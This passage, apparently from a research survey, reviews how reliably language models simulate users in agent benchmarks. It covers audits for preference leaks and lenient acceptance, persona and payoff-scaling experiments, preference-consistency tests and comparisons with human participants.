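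Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, considers fairness for a developer who submits an agent, sees its score and improves it. Kang proves that replacing people with simulated ones is equivalent to changing the population, say from New York to Jakarta, exactly when two conditions hold. The developer sees only the overall score, and that score depends only on the submitted agent, not on who built it or how.

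These conditions make the rules of the test fair, but they don't guarantee a correct ranking. The flight example can meet both conditions and still rank agents wrongly, just as an agent that does best in New York might not do best in Jakarta. When developers run the school test themselves, it fails the condition on scores, because they can read every conversation and tune their agent to the habits of the parents GPT-4.1 simulates.

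Kang also derives how many simulated users are enough to rank two agents. For success rates, a cautious version of the formula is

n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ Δ²

where n is the number of users per agent, Δ is the difference in success rates and δ is the accepted risk of getting the order wrong. At a risk of 5%, the tool agent's overall lead of 10.3 points over the best code agent needs about 280 stakeholders, and the study had 436. The 1.8-point lead with vague stakeholders and yes/no feedback would need about 9,000. These are rough figures, because the formula assumes independent users and the school study uses each utility function four times.

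The formula accounts only for chance. In the flight example, about 160 simulated travellers per agent would be enough to establish the 13.6-point lead, but the wrong agent would still be ahead.

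## Audits of conversations for leaks, broken rules and lenient acceptance

Many of a simulated user's errors can be detected in the transcript if there is a written specification of how the user should behave, such as *AcCoRD*'s rules for revealing each kind of preference. An audit consists of counting departures from the specification in the finished conversations.

The first audits relied on human readers. Several used τ-bench, a family of tests in which a language model plays a customer and the agent handles the request under company policy. In *AURA* (2025), readers found that the simulated customer departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which used GPT-4.1 as the customer, reports customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively.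 In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a newer test in the family, annotators found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

These readers sorted errors by whether each one kept the agent from succeeding. Under that scheme, an error that makes the agent's job easier counts as harmless, although it can distort a test as much as an error that prevents success.

### Turning instructions into a contract

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) grades the simulated customer separately from the agent. Each τ-bench task has private instructions that state who the customer is, what they know and what they want. Standing rules apply to every customer, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. Claude Opus 4.8 turns the instructions and rules into four to eight criteria per task, 2,141 in total. Each criterion must quote the instruction it is based on, concern only the customer, and be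 something a transcript could prove false. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then grades the conversations without being shown which model played the customer.

The criteria cover four kinds of violation:

- Premature disclosure: the customer gives information before the agent asks for it.
- Goal deviation: the customer stops too early, accepts an outcome the instructions forbid, or drops the goal.
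- Lack of grounding: the customer invents facts or claims to have done something it hasn't.
- Missed information: the customer withholds an answer or skips an action the agent requested.

The fidelity score is the share of conversations in which the customer meets every applicable criterion. With 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 75%.

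Seven models played the customer in 375 tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Their fidelity scores ranged from 59.9% to 86.4%. The agent's success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across the seven customer models. Of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, 24.4% contained at least one violation by the customer.

### How a successful task hides a faulty user

One simulated telecom customer opens by giving its name and phone number. The agent still solves the problem, but it doesn't have to ask who is calling, which was part of the test.

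Premature disclosure was the most common violation, with 480 cases, compared with 134 of goal deviation. Goal deviation lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 percentage points on average. Premature disclosure lowered it by only 4.3 points on average, and in the median comparison the success rate was slightly higher with it. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer disclosed information too early. In the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fidelity score of 47.4% and GPT-4.1-mini had one of 73.7%.

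Early disclosure would probably do more damage in a test with a hidden utility function, because such a test measures how well the agent learns the user's preferences. An agent gains little by skipping a routine question, such as asking for a phone number. But if the Ortega parent opened by naming both limits and offering to give up the early start, the agent could find the best timetable at once, and the conversation would count as a full success.

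A single fidelity score isn't enough to choose which model should play the user. The disclosure criteria matter most for a test of elicitation, and across the seven models, fidelity on disclosure had almost no correlation with fidelity on the other criteria (0.07). Without the disclosure criteria, one model rises from sixth place to third and another falls from fourth to last.

### Following a goal through the conversation

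A verdict on a whole conversation doesn't show where the simulator went wrong. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called User Goal State Tracking, in which a language model splits the user's goal into parts and updates the status of each part after every exchange.

| Part of the goal | Example | Status at the start | How it changes |
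| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile | Lives in New York | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one contradiction |
| Policy | Reveals little about themselves | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one breach |
| Preference | Wants the cheapest flight | Misaligned | Aligned once the user expresses it |
| Task objective | Book a flight | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
| Requirement | Add one checked bag | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |

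Counting "attempted" as success avoids blaming the simulator when the agent fails. The rule for preferences is more questionable, because a simulated traveller who asks for the cheapest flight and then books the most expensive one without objecting would still pass. A traveller who lists every preference in the first message would also pass, although Jain and Sandhu penalise this.

Five open models, given only a prompt, failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts on average. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, attempted or completed at least 97.9% of the task objectives in all three sets of tasks, but followed only 65.6%, 46.1% and 31.0% of the policies, which say how the user should behave. This is worrying for designs like the school study, where vague and precise stakeholders differ only in their rules about how to talk.

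Mehri and colleagues then used the tracked states to improve the simulators. The simplest method, steering, shows the model the current state before each reply. The researchers also trained two small models on 1,000 conversations that a steered Llama 3.3 70B had generated, including its written reasoning about the goal. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for replies that fitted the five kinds of goal part. After training, the models worked without the tracker. The table gives the average success rate across the five kinds.

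| Model and tasks | Prompt only | Steering | Trained on conversations | Reinforcement learning added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, airline | 82.7% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 81.8% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, retail | 82.0% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 82.8% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mixed bookings | 61.3% | 63.7% | 72.3% | 75.4% |
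| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed bookings | 72.9% | 71.6% | 73.7% | 80.0% |

The gains on airline tasks are encouraging because those tasks were not in the training data. Retail tasks improved least, even though the training data included them. Some losses are not visible in the averages. On the mixed bookings, Llama's success on task objectives rose from 86.1% to 99.7%, but its consistency with the user's profile fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. The same tracking method supplied both the rewards and the scores, so part of the improvement may be skill at scoring well under that method.

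A scripted environment allows a more exact check. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a plan, such as trying the 7 am train, then the 8 am one, and taking a taxi only if every train booking fails. A script sets which attempts fail, and software compares each booking request with the plan.

One model acting as the simulated user followed the whole plan in 62.8% of runs when the assistant named only the task that had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. The repetition apparently helped the model keep track of what it had already tried. An agent that recaps could therefore score higher partly because it helps the simulated user follow the plan. A bias like this, which favors some agents over others, can reverse a ranking.

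Teja and colleagues had the simulator write down, before each reply, what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. With these notes, success stayed between 90.6% and 96.0% across five styles of assistant. Repeating the full goal at every turn was worse than doing nothing, lowering success from 72.6% to 64.2% with the tersest assistant. Keeping notes lowered the success rate of the smallest model tested from 25.2% to 16.8%.

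### Shoppers who settle for the wrong product

It is easier to check whether a simulated user followed a plan than whether it made the right choice. *SALESSIM* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes choices checkable by giving simulated shoppers preferences they may give up and dealbreakers they may not. Each shopper comes with a list of acceptable products, and for some shoppers the shop has none. A decision is correct if the shopper buys an acceptable product that the salesperson recommended, or buys nothing when the salesperson recommended nothing acceptable.

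In the revised paper, which renames the test CustomerSim, the two best models decided correctly in 73.1% and 72.3% of conversations. The paper doesn't separate the errors into lenient purchases and refusals of acceptable products, so the best model made lenient purchases in at most 27% of conversations, and probably fewer.

In one published failure, a shopper asks for a rugged hiking watch with GPS recording and long battery life. The salesperson replies that nothing in the catalogue fits and suggests looking elsewhere. The shopper asks for the closest match, learns that it needs a phone for GPS and isn't listed as rugged, and buys it anyway.

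Leniency can raise or lower an agent's score. A lenient shopper makes a poor agent look good when a purchase counts as a success, but makes the agent look worse when a hidden utility function scores the purchase, much like the school stakeholders who ended their conversations early.

The training method, UserGRPO, uses reinforcement learning to reward correct final decisions, sound reasoning and natural wording. With it, Gemma 3's share of correct decisions rose from 41.7% to 65.2%, but ordinary training on example conversations had already brought the model to about 63%, so the reinforcement learning may have added little.

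The first version of the paper reports different results for the same method. There, UserGRPO raised another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 51.7% to 65.5%, while training on examples alone reached only 52.7%. Training helped in both versions, but the part of it responsible for the improvement differed. In both, the trained model still did worse than the best untrained one, so anyone choosing a simulator might do better to start with a stronger model.

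A prompt asking for more human-like language reduced the number of requirements Gemma 3 listed in its first message from 5.22 to 1.81, compared with 2.99 for real shoppers. It also reduced correct decisions from 41.7% to 24.9%. Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that prompting involves a tradeoff between human-like style and faithful decisions. That may be too general, because in the first version such a prompt raised Qwen's correct decisions from 51.7% to 61.4%.

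### Separating leaks from feedback

The surest way to stop a simulated user from leaking its preferences is to withhold them from the model that plays the user, as *VitaBench 2.0* does. This works only if the user never has to react based on those preferences. Li and colleagues' MemPABench requires users who do react, because the assistant has to learn from their reactions how they like to work. Later sessions test whether the assistant remembers.

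Li and colleagues therefore limit what the simulator can give away. If the user should reveal a fact only at a certain step, the simulator doesn't receive it until then. The simulator writes its private notes in separate blocks, which the software removes before passing the message to the assistant. Automatic checks also search each message for traces of the instructions. They rejected 43 messages, and all 21,093 that reached the assistant passed.

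Deciding what counts as a leak is harder. In one session, the assistant sends a text without asking, and the user objects that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first." This comes close to stating the hidden setting, but Li and colleagues count it as legitimate feedback because it responds to something the assistant has just done. It would be a leak if the user announced the preference unprompted, or referred to an earlier session during a test.

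The same distinction would clarify the school study's ban on implying anything private. A vague parent who sees a timetable and says its peak is too high is giving feedback, whereas opening the conversation with the exact limit would leak it.

After the experiments, Li and colleagues audited 48,754 sentences by the simulated users. A filter flagged suspicious wording, and Claude Opus 5.5 read 1,839 sentences, including all those flagged. The researchers reviewed about 300 of these, including every one the model had marked as a possible leak. The audit found no leaks among the 1,839 sentences. Of these, 1,032 commented on the assistant's current reply, 21 turned such a comment into a general request, and the rest concerned the task or matched the filter by chance.

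This evidence is weaker if the filter missed leaks. The audit included a random sample of 450 unflagged sentences and found no leaks in them. That makes a leak rate above about 0.7% unlikely among unflagged sentences, but 0.7% of the nearly 48,000 unflagged sentences would still be about 300 leaks.

The assistants' results are more reassuring about leaks. Assistants with no memory of earlier sessions chose the right setting in 49.6% of the test sessions, compared with 45.2% expected from random choice. They would have done much better if the simulated users had often revealed their settings during the tests.

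### Checking the auditor

Language models did much of the reading in these audits, and they make mistakes, so people usually check them by labeling a sample without seeing the model's labels. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), two models searched 19,390 messages from simulated users for unsupported claims and flagged 6.33% of the messages. Two human reviewers then judged 60 flagged and 60 clean messages. Both agreed with all the clean labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30, so only about half of the flagged messages may contain unsupported claims.

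All 60 of the clean labels checked were correct, but the 95% interval still allows for errors in up to 6% of clean labels. That would be nearly 1,100 missed messages, almost as many as the models flagged.

Human annotators also disagree with one another. In *SimInter* (2026), three of the researchers checked a model auditor's decisions to keep or remove 105 turns. The majority agreed with the auditor on 100 turns, but when the three also had to grade how serious a problem was, they were unanimous on only 70. Mehri and colleagues report that the goal tracker had 85.7% agreement with human annotators overall but only 72.7% on policies, which makes it least reliable on the rules that simulators seem to break most.

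Published examples can also contain mistakes. Pruksachatkun and colleagues fault a simulated shopper for calling a dress machine-washable when the salesperson had never confirmed its care instructions. But in the conversation they print, the salesperson recommends machine washing when it first describes the dress. It couldn't confirm the fabric, which the shopper had asked about but didn't pursue.

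Records of actions can catch errors that a model grader misses. In the telecom tasks, the customer has to take actions such as changing a phone setting, and the software logs whether it did. Jain and Sandhu found that the customer skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those 54, the model grader had passed every criterion. Apart from this check, one of the two researchers reviewed ten tasks and 50 further criteria and judgments, so the 24.4% figure is rough. Missed errors would make it too low, and false alarms would make it too high.

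Planted errors would give a better estimate of how many errors an auditor finds. *CompliBench* (2026) replaces 30% of an agent's workflow rules with altered ones, so the researchers know where the agent will break the original rules and can test whether a model judge detects the violations. Researchers could test audits of simulated users the same way, by inserting early disclosures into a known share of conversations and counting how many the auditor finds.

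### Mistakes in the specification itself

An audit can show that a simulated user broke a written rule, but it assumes the rule is correct. *Memphis* (2026), a test in which agents have to get lamps delivered, developed its simulator in rounds. In each round, an auditor searched the records for points where the simulator or the grader had changed what happened. Every audit missed one error because each simulated technician followed its written entry.

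A clear rule can also fail to match how real users behave. The simulated telecom customer who opens with a name and phone number violates its contract, but plenty of real callers begin that way. Jain and Sandhu say that their score measures adherence to the contract, not realism. Teja and colleagues point out that real users go back to earlier tasks, which the plans in their study never allow.

The school study's sample prompt has the same kind of flaw, because its table and formula don't match. An Ortega parent that followed the table and rejected its own best timetable would pass an audit against the table, but the agent's success would not be counted.

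## Experiments on whether choices follow the assigned preferences

In the Ortega conversation, the simulated parent sounds pleased with a worse timetable. The transcript doesn't show whether this happened because of the character description, the role or a misread utility table. Experiments can separate such causes by keeping the preferences fixed and changing only the persona or the form of the question. A simulated user that follows its assigned preferences should make the same choices despite these changes.

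### Roles that pull against the payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, set up games with four players: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a group of citizens. Each player has two options and can't see what the others choose. The industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or doesn't, the activist campaigns or saves resources, and the citizens buy green or buy cheap. A table lists each player's payoff for all 16 outcomes. In a scenario about a debt crisis, the industrialist gets at least 9.5 for polluting and at most 3 for producing cleanly, so polluting gives it a higher payoff whatever the others do.

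An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Four green choices form an equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and four polluting or passive choices form an equilibrium in the other 12.

The researchers varied whether the players had personas and whether they saw the payoff table or only a story about the situation. In each game, the same model played all four roles. The table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium. Each condition included 205 games in which the payoffs favored green choices and 60 in which they favored polluting.

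| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Polluting pays* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Green choices pay* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
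| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

When polluting had the higher payoff, players with a persona never reached an equilibrium if they could see the payoffs. This is a problem for any design that puts a persona and a utility table in the same prompt and relies on the simulated user to follow the table.

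The zeros don't mean that every player ignored the table, because all four choices have to fit the equilibrium. An activist who campaigns in character can prevent it alone. The industrialist's persona hardly conflicts with polluting, since it prefers "profitability and flexibility". In one published example with a persona and visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B plays the industrialist, cites the payoffs of 15 and 14, and pollutes.

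Besides omitting the persona, the neutral prompt includes an instruction to choose "based on the payoff information provided", which the persona descriptions lack. An appendix mentions an instruction to look for an equilibrium whenever payoffs are visible, which would narrow this difference, but the printed prompt doesn't include it. The 90% for Qwen2.5-32B may therefore be due as much to the added instruction as to the missing persona.

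I doubt that this model was simply following the payoffs even then. In the same condition, it reached an equilibrium in only 16.6% of the games where the payoffs favour green choices. Some of those failures could have happened because players guessed wrongly about one another, but a prompt about "a strategic game" may also push a model towards selfish-looking choices regardless of the payoffs.

The personas can't be the only source of the bias against polluting, because Llama and Mistral never reached a polluting equilibrium without them either. The descriptions of the options are also loaded. The polluting option is worded as "Maximize profit via lax pollution controls", which few models are trained to favor.

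Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried several wordings of the personas, including one that instructed players to maximise their numerical payoff and use the persona only for style. GPT-4.1 receives a similar instruction in the school study. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report only how much the outcomes varied across all the wordings (an average of 2.2 to 2.4 distinct outcomes per scenario), so it is unclear whether that instruction worked.

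### The size of the numbers

All four of those models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, in 10,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, with each model playing against a copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

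The researchers multiplied every penalty in the game by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. This is like changing from dollars to cents, so a player who cares only about the penalties should play as before. But the models' rates of cooperation changed substantially, often rising for some models and falling for others.

The scale of the penalties also changed the effect of the persona, a single line that read either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, the Claude and Gemini models cooperated more when told they were cooperative, as expected. The game's story is a criminal interrogation, so a model might think a "cooperative" suspect is one who helps the police. That could explain the reversal, but not why it depends on the size of the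 penalties.

The Ortega parent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and Ann's are mostly around 50. Multiplying the parent's utilities by 100 wouldn't change its preferences, but it might change how a model acts on them. Drossman and colleagues used only one scale, so their results can't rule this out.

### A trait for browsing that changes what users like

Persona traits that are meant to be unrelated to preferences can also interfere with them. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines Agent4Rec and SimUSER, two simulators for testing recommender systems. Their simulated users have tastes and an activity trait, which is supposed to determine only how long they browse.

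The researchers took users with low activity and changed the trait to high, leaving their tastes alone. Each user saw a list of 20 films or CDs, four to a page and best matches first, and could leave after any page. In the good lists, half of the items suited the user. In the worst lists, only two of the 20 did. GPT-4o-mini played the users, with these results for films:

| List and simulator | Pages viewed, low activity | Pages viewed, high activity | Satisfaction, low activity | Satisfaction, high activity |
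| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good list, Agent4Rec | 1.00 | 3.10 | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| Good list, SimUSER | 4.44 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 7.12 |
| Worst list, Agent4Rec | 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.06 | 6.51 |
| Worst list, SimUSER | 2.02 | 4.99 | 3.89 | 6.03 |

Active Agent4Rec users were about twice as satisfied with the worst list as inactive users were with the good list. A recommender tested on more active users could therefore score higher than a much better one tested on less active users. When both lists are tested on the same users, the good list still scores higher, but only by 0.12 among inactive users.

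The most informative result is SimUSER's on the good list, where higher activity added only half a page of browsing but raised satisfaction by 2.27. Seeing more films is unlikely to explain the whole increase. By comparison, raising the traits for conformity and variety of taste changed satisfaction with films in Agent4Rec by less than 0.2.

In the film data, more active real users gave lower ratings on average (Kendall's tau = −0.366). For CDs the correlation was only −0.069, which is too weak to say much about individual users.

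Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Kim and colleagues show that pages matched users' favourite categories less well when activity was high. But the lists get worse from page to page, so anyone who browses further will see worse pages even if their tastes stay the same.

Their fix, called PQA, makes the decision to leave depend on how well a page matches the user's preferences. It uses the user's history to calculate how many of their five favourite categories an item typically belongs to, giving recent sessions more weight. If that number is 1.5 and the four films on the current page average 0.75, the ratio is 0.5. For films, a ratio below 0.7 is labelled "below", and this label is included in the model's prompt.

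The user must leave after two such pages in a row, however active they are. After a page that meets the user's standard, an inactive user must look at one more before leaving. Between these cases, the activity trait still affects whether the user leaves.

PQA reduced browsing through poor pages and the inflated satisfaction that went with it. The rule partly guarantees shorter browsing, so this result doesn't show that the model now judges films independently of the trait. Kim and colleagues also trained a recommender on the simulated choices, which is a more independent check. With Agent4Rec and high activity, PQA raised the recommender's ranking score for films only from 0.2945 to 0.2950. The gain was larger with low activity, from 0.2819 to 0.3046, although over-browsing wasn't the problem there.

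A hidden utility function would avoid part of this problem, because a film that doesn't suit the user would score badly even if the user claimed to be satisfied. But an active user could still accept the film, so designers who tell a simulated stakeholder to be patient or persistent should check that they haven't also made it easier or harder to please.

### Asking for the same preference in two ways

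Many simulated users have no numbers in their prompts, only a description of what they want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model reads such a description as one set of preferences. They gave six models short statements like "Keeping the fare low is my main priority" and asked two types of question:

- An item query asks for the most the person would pay for one item, such as a flight.
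- An offer-pair query describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the person to like both offers equally.

Ann's flights show what consistent answers would look like. Turning down every flight has a utility of 36 for her. The most she would pay for flight A is therefore $240, since its utility at that price is 100 − 24 − 40 = 36. For flight B, which lands five hours earlier, the limit is $440.

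Flight A costs $180, so it leaves her $60 better off than not flying. Flight B costs $260 and leaves her $180 better off. The price-adjusted difference is

(440 − 260) − (240 − 180) = $120

An offer-pair query should give the same answer, $120, because if flight B cost that much more, its utility would be 100 − 38 − 20 = 42, the same as flight A's. Suppose a model playing Ann gives the two limits above but answers the offer-pair query with $90. No single set of preferences fits all three answers, and the $30 discrepancy is about 14% of the average price of the two flights. If the model instead answered −$20, an assistant relying on that answer would book flight A, while one relying on the two limits would book flight B.

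Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to each question. They then looked for the set of dollar values, one per item, that best reproduced all the averages. This is a generous test because the values don't have to follow any formula. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of typical prices. The last two columns cover 48 direct comparisons between the two types of question.

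| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Clear disagreements | Opposite choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

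All six models failed the joint test, which covered nine combinations of a description and a set of items. Five models failed on all nine, and Qwen failed on four. Qwen's error for hotels was the largest of all, so its fewer failures don't show that it was the most consistent. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

The type of question must have changed the answers systematically, because a vague description alone doesn't explain these failures. "Keeping the fare low" doesn't specify how much an hour is worth, so a model might assume $20 on one call and $50 on the next. But if it drew these values in the same way for both types of question, the averages would still agree.

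The hotel figures aren't directly comparable with the others, so they may be less alarming than they look. The hotels differed only in star rating and price, which was $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. The fit also had only three values to adjust for 23 questions per description, compared with 19 for 38 questions about flights, so it had less room to absorb errors.

The errors for hotels were larger but reversed fewer choices. Of the 19 opposite choices in the table, 12 concerned flights and only one concerned hotels. An error of a few per cent can reverse a choice between two similar flights, while a much larger error may not matter when one hotel is clearly the better deal. Simulated users are therefore least reliable on close decisions, where an assistant's help should matter most.

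Ford and colleagues also compared a direct answer with the sum of several smaller steps. For Ann, going from flight A to C is worth $60 and from C to B another $60, which adds up to the same $120 as going directly from A to B. The models did better on this test in most cases, but errors grew with many small steps. With GPT-OSS 120B, the average error rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with 16. The test used only four paths, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the growing error is a reason to worry about assistants that lead a simulated user through a long series of small changes.

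The audit made each call separately, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. In a conversation, where it could see that it had said $240, it might stick to that figure or drift further. The audit also had no human baseline. People are inconsistent about what they would pay too, and without asking them the same questions, we can't tell whether the models are worse. But even humanlike inconsistency is a problem for a test with a hidden utility function, because the test is scored as if all the answers came from one set of preferences.

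### Why two models agreed in an auction

An earlier study seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) simulated 27 bidders in auctions of electronics, preserves, and scooters and bikes. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave broadly similar values for bundles of items when they read the same description of a bidder. Repeating a question ten times with the same description also gave a narrow range of answers.

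The descriptions were much more specific than those in Ford and colleagues' audit. One bidder, Cecilia, wants an Apple Pencil Pro for her digital art. Her description lists the pencil's value as $120 and the value of an iPad Air with the pencil as $720, and gives rules for discounting items that don't help her work. The prompt instructs the model to use a stated value if there is one, and otherwise to work from the closest bundle that has one. Two models that follow this procedure are unlikely to assign very different values.

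Even so, some guesswork remains. Asked about an iPad Air with an older pencil, GPT-4o-mini starts from $600 for the tablet, guesses $80 for the pencil, and then takes 10% off the total because it isn't the Pro model, although the lower guess for the pencil had already allowed for that. This gives $612. Cecilia's description also includes a premium of 20% to 30% for items that work well together, but the stated $720 is just the sum of the two prices. A model that applied the premium would have reached a very different value without contradicting the text.

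The two studies also tested different things. Huang and colleagues compared two models on one type of question, so their comparison wouldn't reveal a bias caused by the question, which would affect both models. They judged agreement from a plot of one model's values against the other's, where an error of 2% to 6%, as in the flight and apartment audits, could easily look like close agreement.

Software keeps the bidders consistent during the auction. It collects a value for every bundle in advance, ensures that adding an item never lowers the value, and uses the stored values to answer later questions about prices and bundles. The model still answers open-ended questions from the written description, so those answers can contradict the bidder's stored values.

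A model can give stable values if the description contains most of the numbers, the question always has the same form, and software stores the answers. Ford and colleagues removed all three conditions.

Consistent answers also don't guarantee consistent behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that models with coherent preferences of their own wrote no better when promised an outcome they ranked highly.

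### Words, tables and tools

Describing a stakeholder's utility function in words is the riskiest of the three ways to assign it if the score depends on exact trade-offs. Words also give only coarse control over a model's behaviour. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that prompts meant to make a model more cautious with investments also activate unrelated concepts and do not easily change its behaviour gradually. Adjusting the model's internal activity directly gave smoother changes. Changing "cares about costs" to "cares a lot about costs" is therefore unlikely to produce the difference between weights of 0.33 and 0.42.

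Stating amounts and rules makes a description more reliable, as Cecilia's shows, but also makes it more like a table. A table specifies the trade-offs, but the game experiments suggest that a model may still choose according to its role, at least if nothing in the prompt gives the numbers priority. The roles that Drossman and colleagues assign carry the same risk.

A utility-check tool is the best protection against inconsistent valuations, because it always gives the same timetable the same score. But it can't make the model act on that score. The Ortega parent had detailed feedback from such a tool and still welcomed a timetable that scored lower than the one before. Software could also make the final decision to accept or refuse, as it does for the bidders' choices in the auction, and leave only the wording to the model. This would prevent early exits and lenient purchases, but the simulated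 user would also never make the mistakes a person makes.

None of these experiments compares presenting the same persona's preferences in words, in a table and through a tool. The school study's materials would make this easy. Five of the Ortega parent's timetables form ten pairs, and the utility function determines which timetable the parent should prefer in each pair. A researcher could ask GPT-4.1 to choose from every pair under each of the four roles, with each of the three methods, and with utilities on a scale of 1 or 100. This would take 240 short questions. Any choice that changed with the role or the scale would reveal a fault before the first full conversation.

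## Comparisons with human participants

GPT-4.1 could answer all 240 of those questions as the Ortega parent's utility function requires and still talk to the agent differently from a person with the same preferences. To check for such differences, researchers give people the same task and the same agent as the simulator. Most of these comparisons use simulators that have a goal or a profile but no utility function, so only some of their findings apply to simulated stakeholders.

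### People in the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* uses 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Each of the 451 participants read a customer's instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played that customer in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The same agent then handled the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's as follows:

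| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asks for a name and postcode, the human participant types "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the return takes eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answers in full sentences, explains that it doesn't remember the order number, and finishes in three turns.

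The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching up to 77.8%. It was lower with four models trained to imitate people or characters, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions.

The human baseline conversations are also somewhat tidier than real customers' would be. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen them and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. People who forget much of what they came for are probably underrepresented, so the gap between simulated users and real customers may be wider than measured.

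The school study probably has the same problem with overly informative users. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to put everything into one message, the stakeholder who wanted Muir to open earlier wrote about 180 words and asked to see the full timetable for each option. People who answer in three words would convey less, so the 26.3% success rate in that condition is likely too high for them. The direction of the error is harder to guess for full conversations, because clear messages help the agent but GPT-4.1's tendency to leave early hurts it.

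The researchers also had models rate the agent in conversations that people had rated. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Such ratings don't enter a normalised score, but a model that gives higher ratings may also respond too favourably during the conversation. The Ortega parent's praise for a worse timetable fits that pattern.

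People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scoring, which passes a conversation if the final records match the expected ones. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successful. Some may have missed an error in the records. Others may have been content with a result the benchmark didn't allow for, just as a real parent might be happy with a timetable that scores 0.9.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The researchers combined behaviour, ratings and agents' success rates in an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Similarly, in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 was hardly better than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, at writing messages that could pass for a particular user's. Drossman and colleagues may be right that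 better models will follow a utility table more faithfully, but these comparisons give little reason to expect more lifelike conversation, though they predate the current generation of models.

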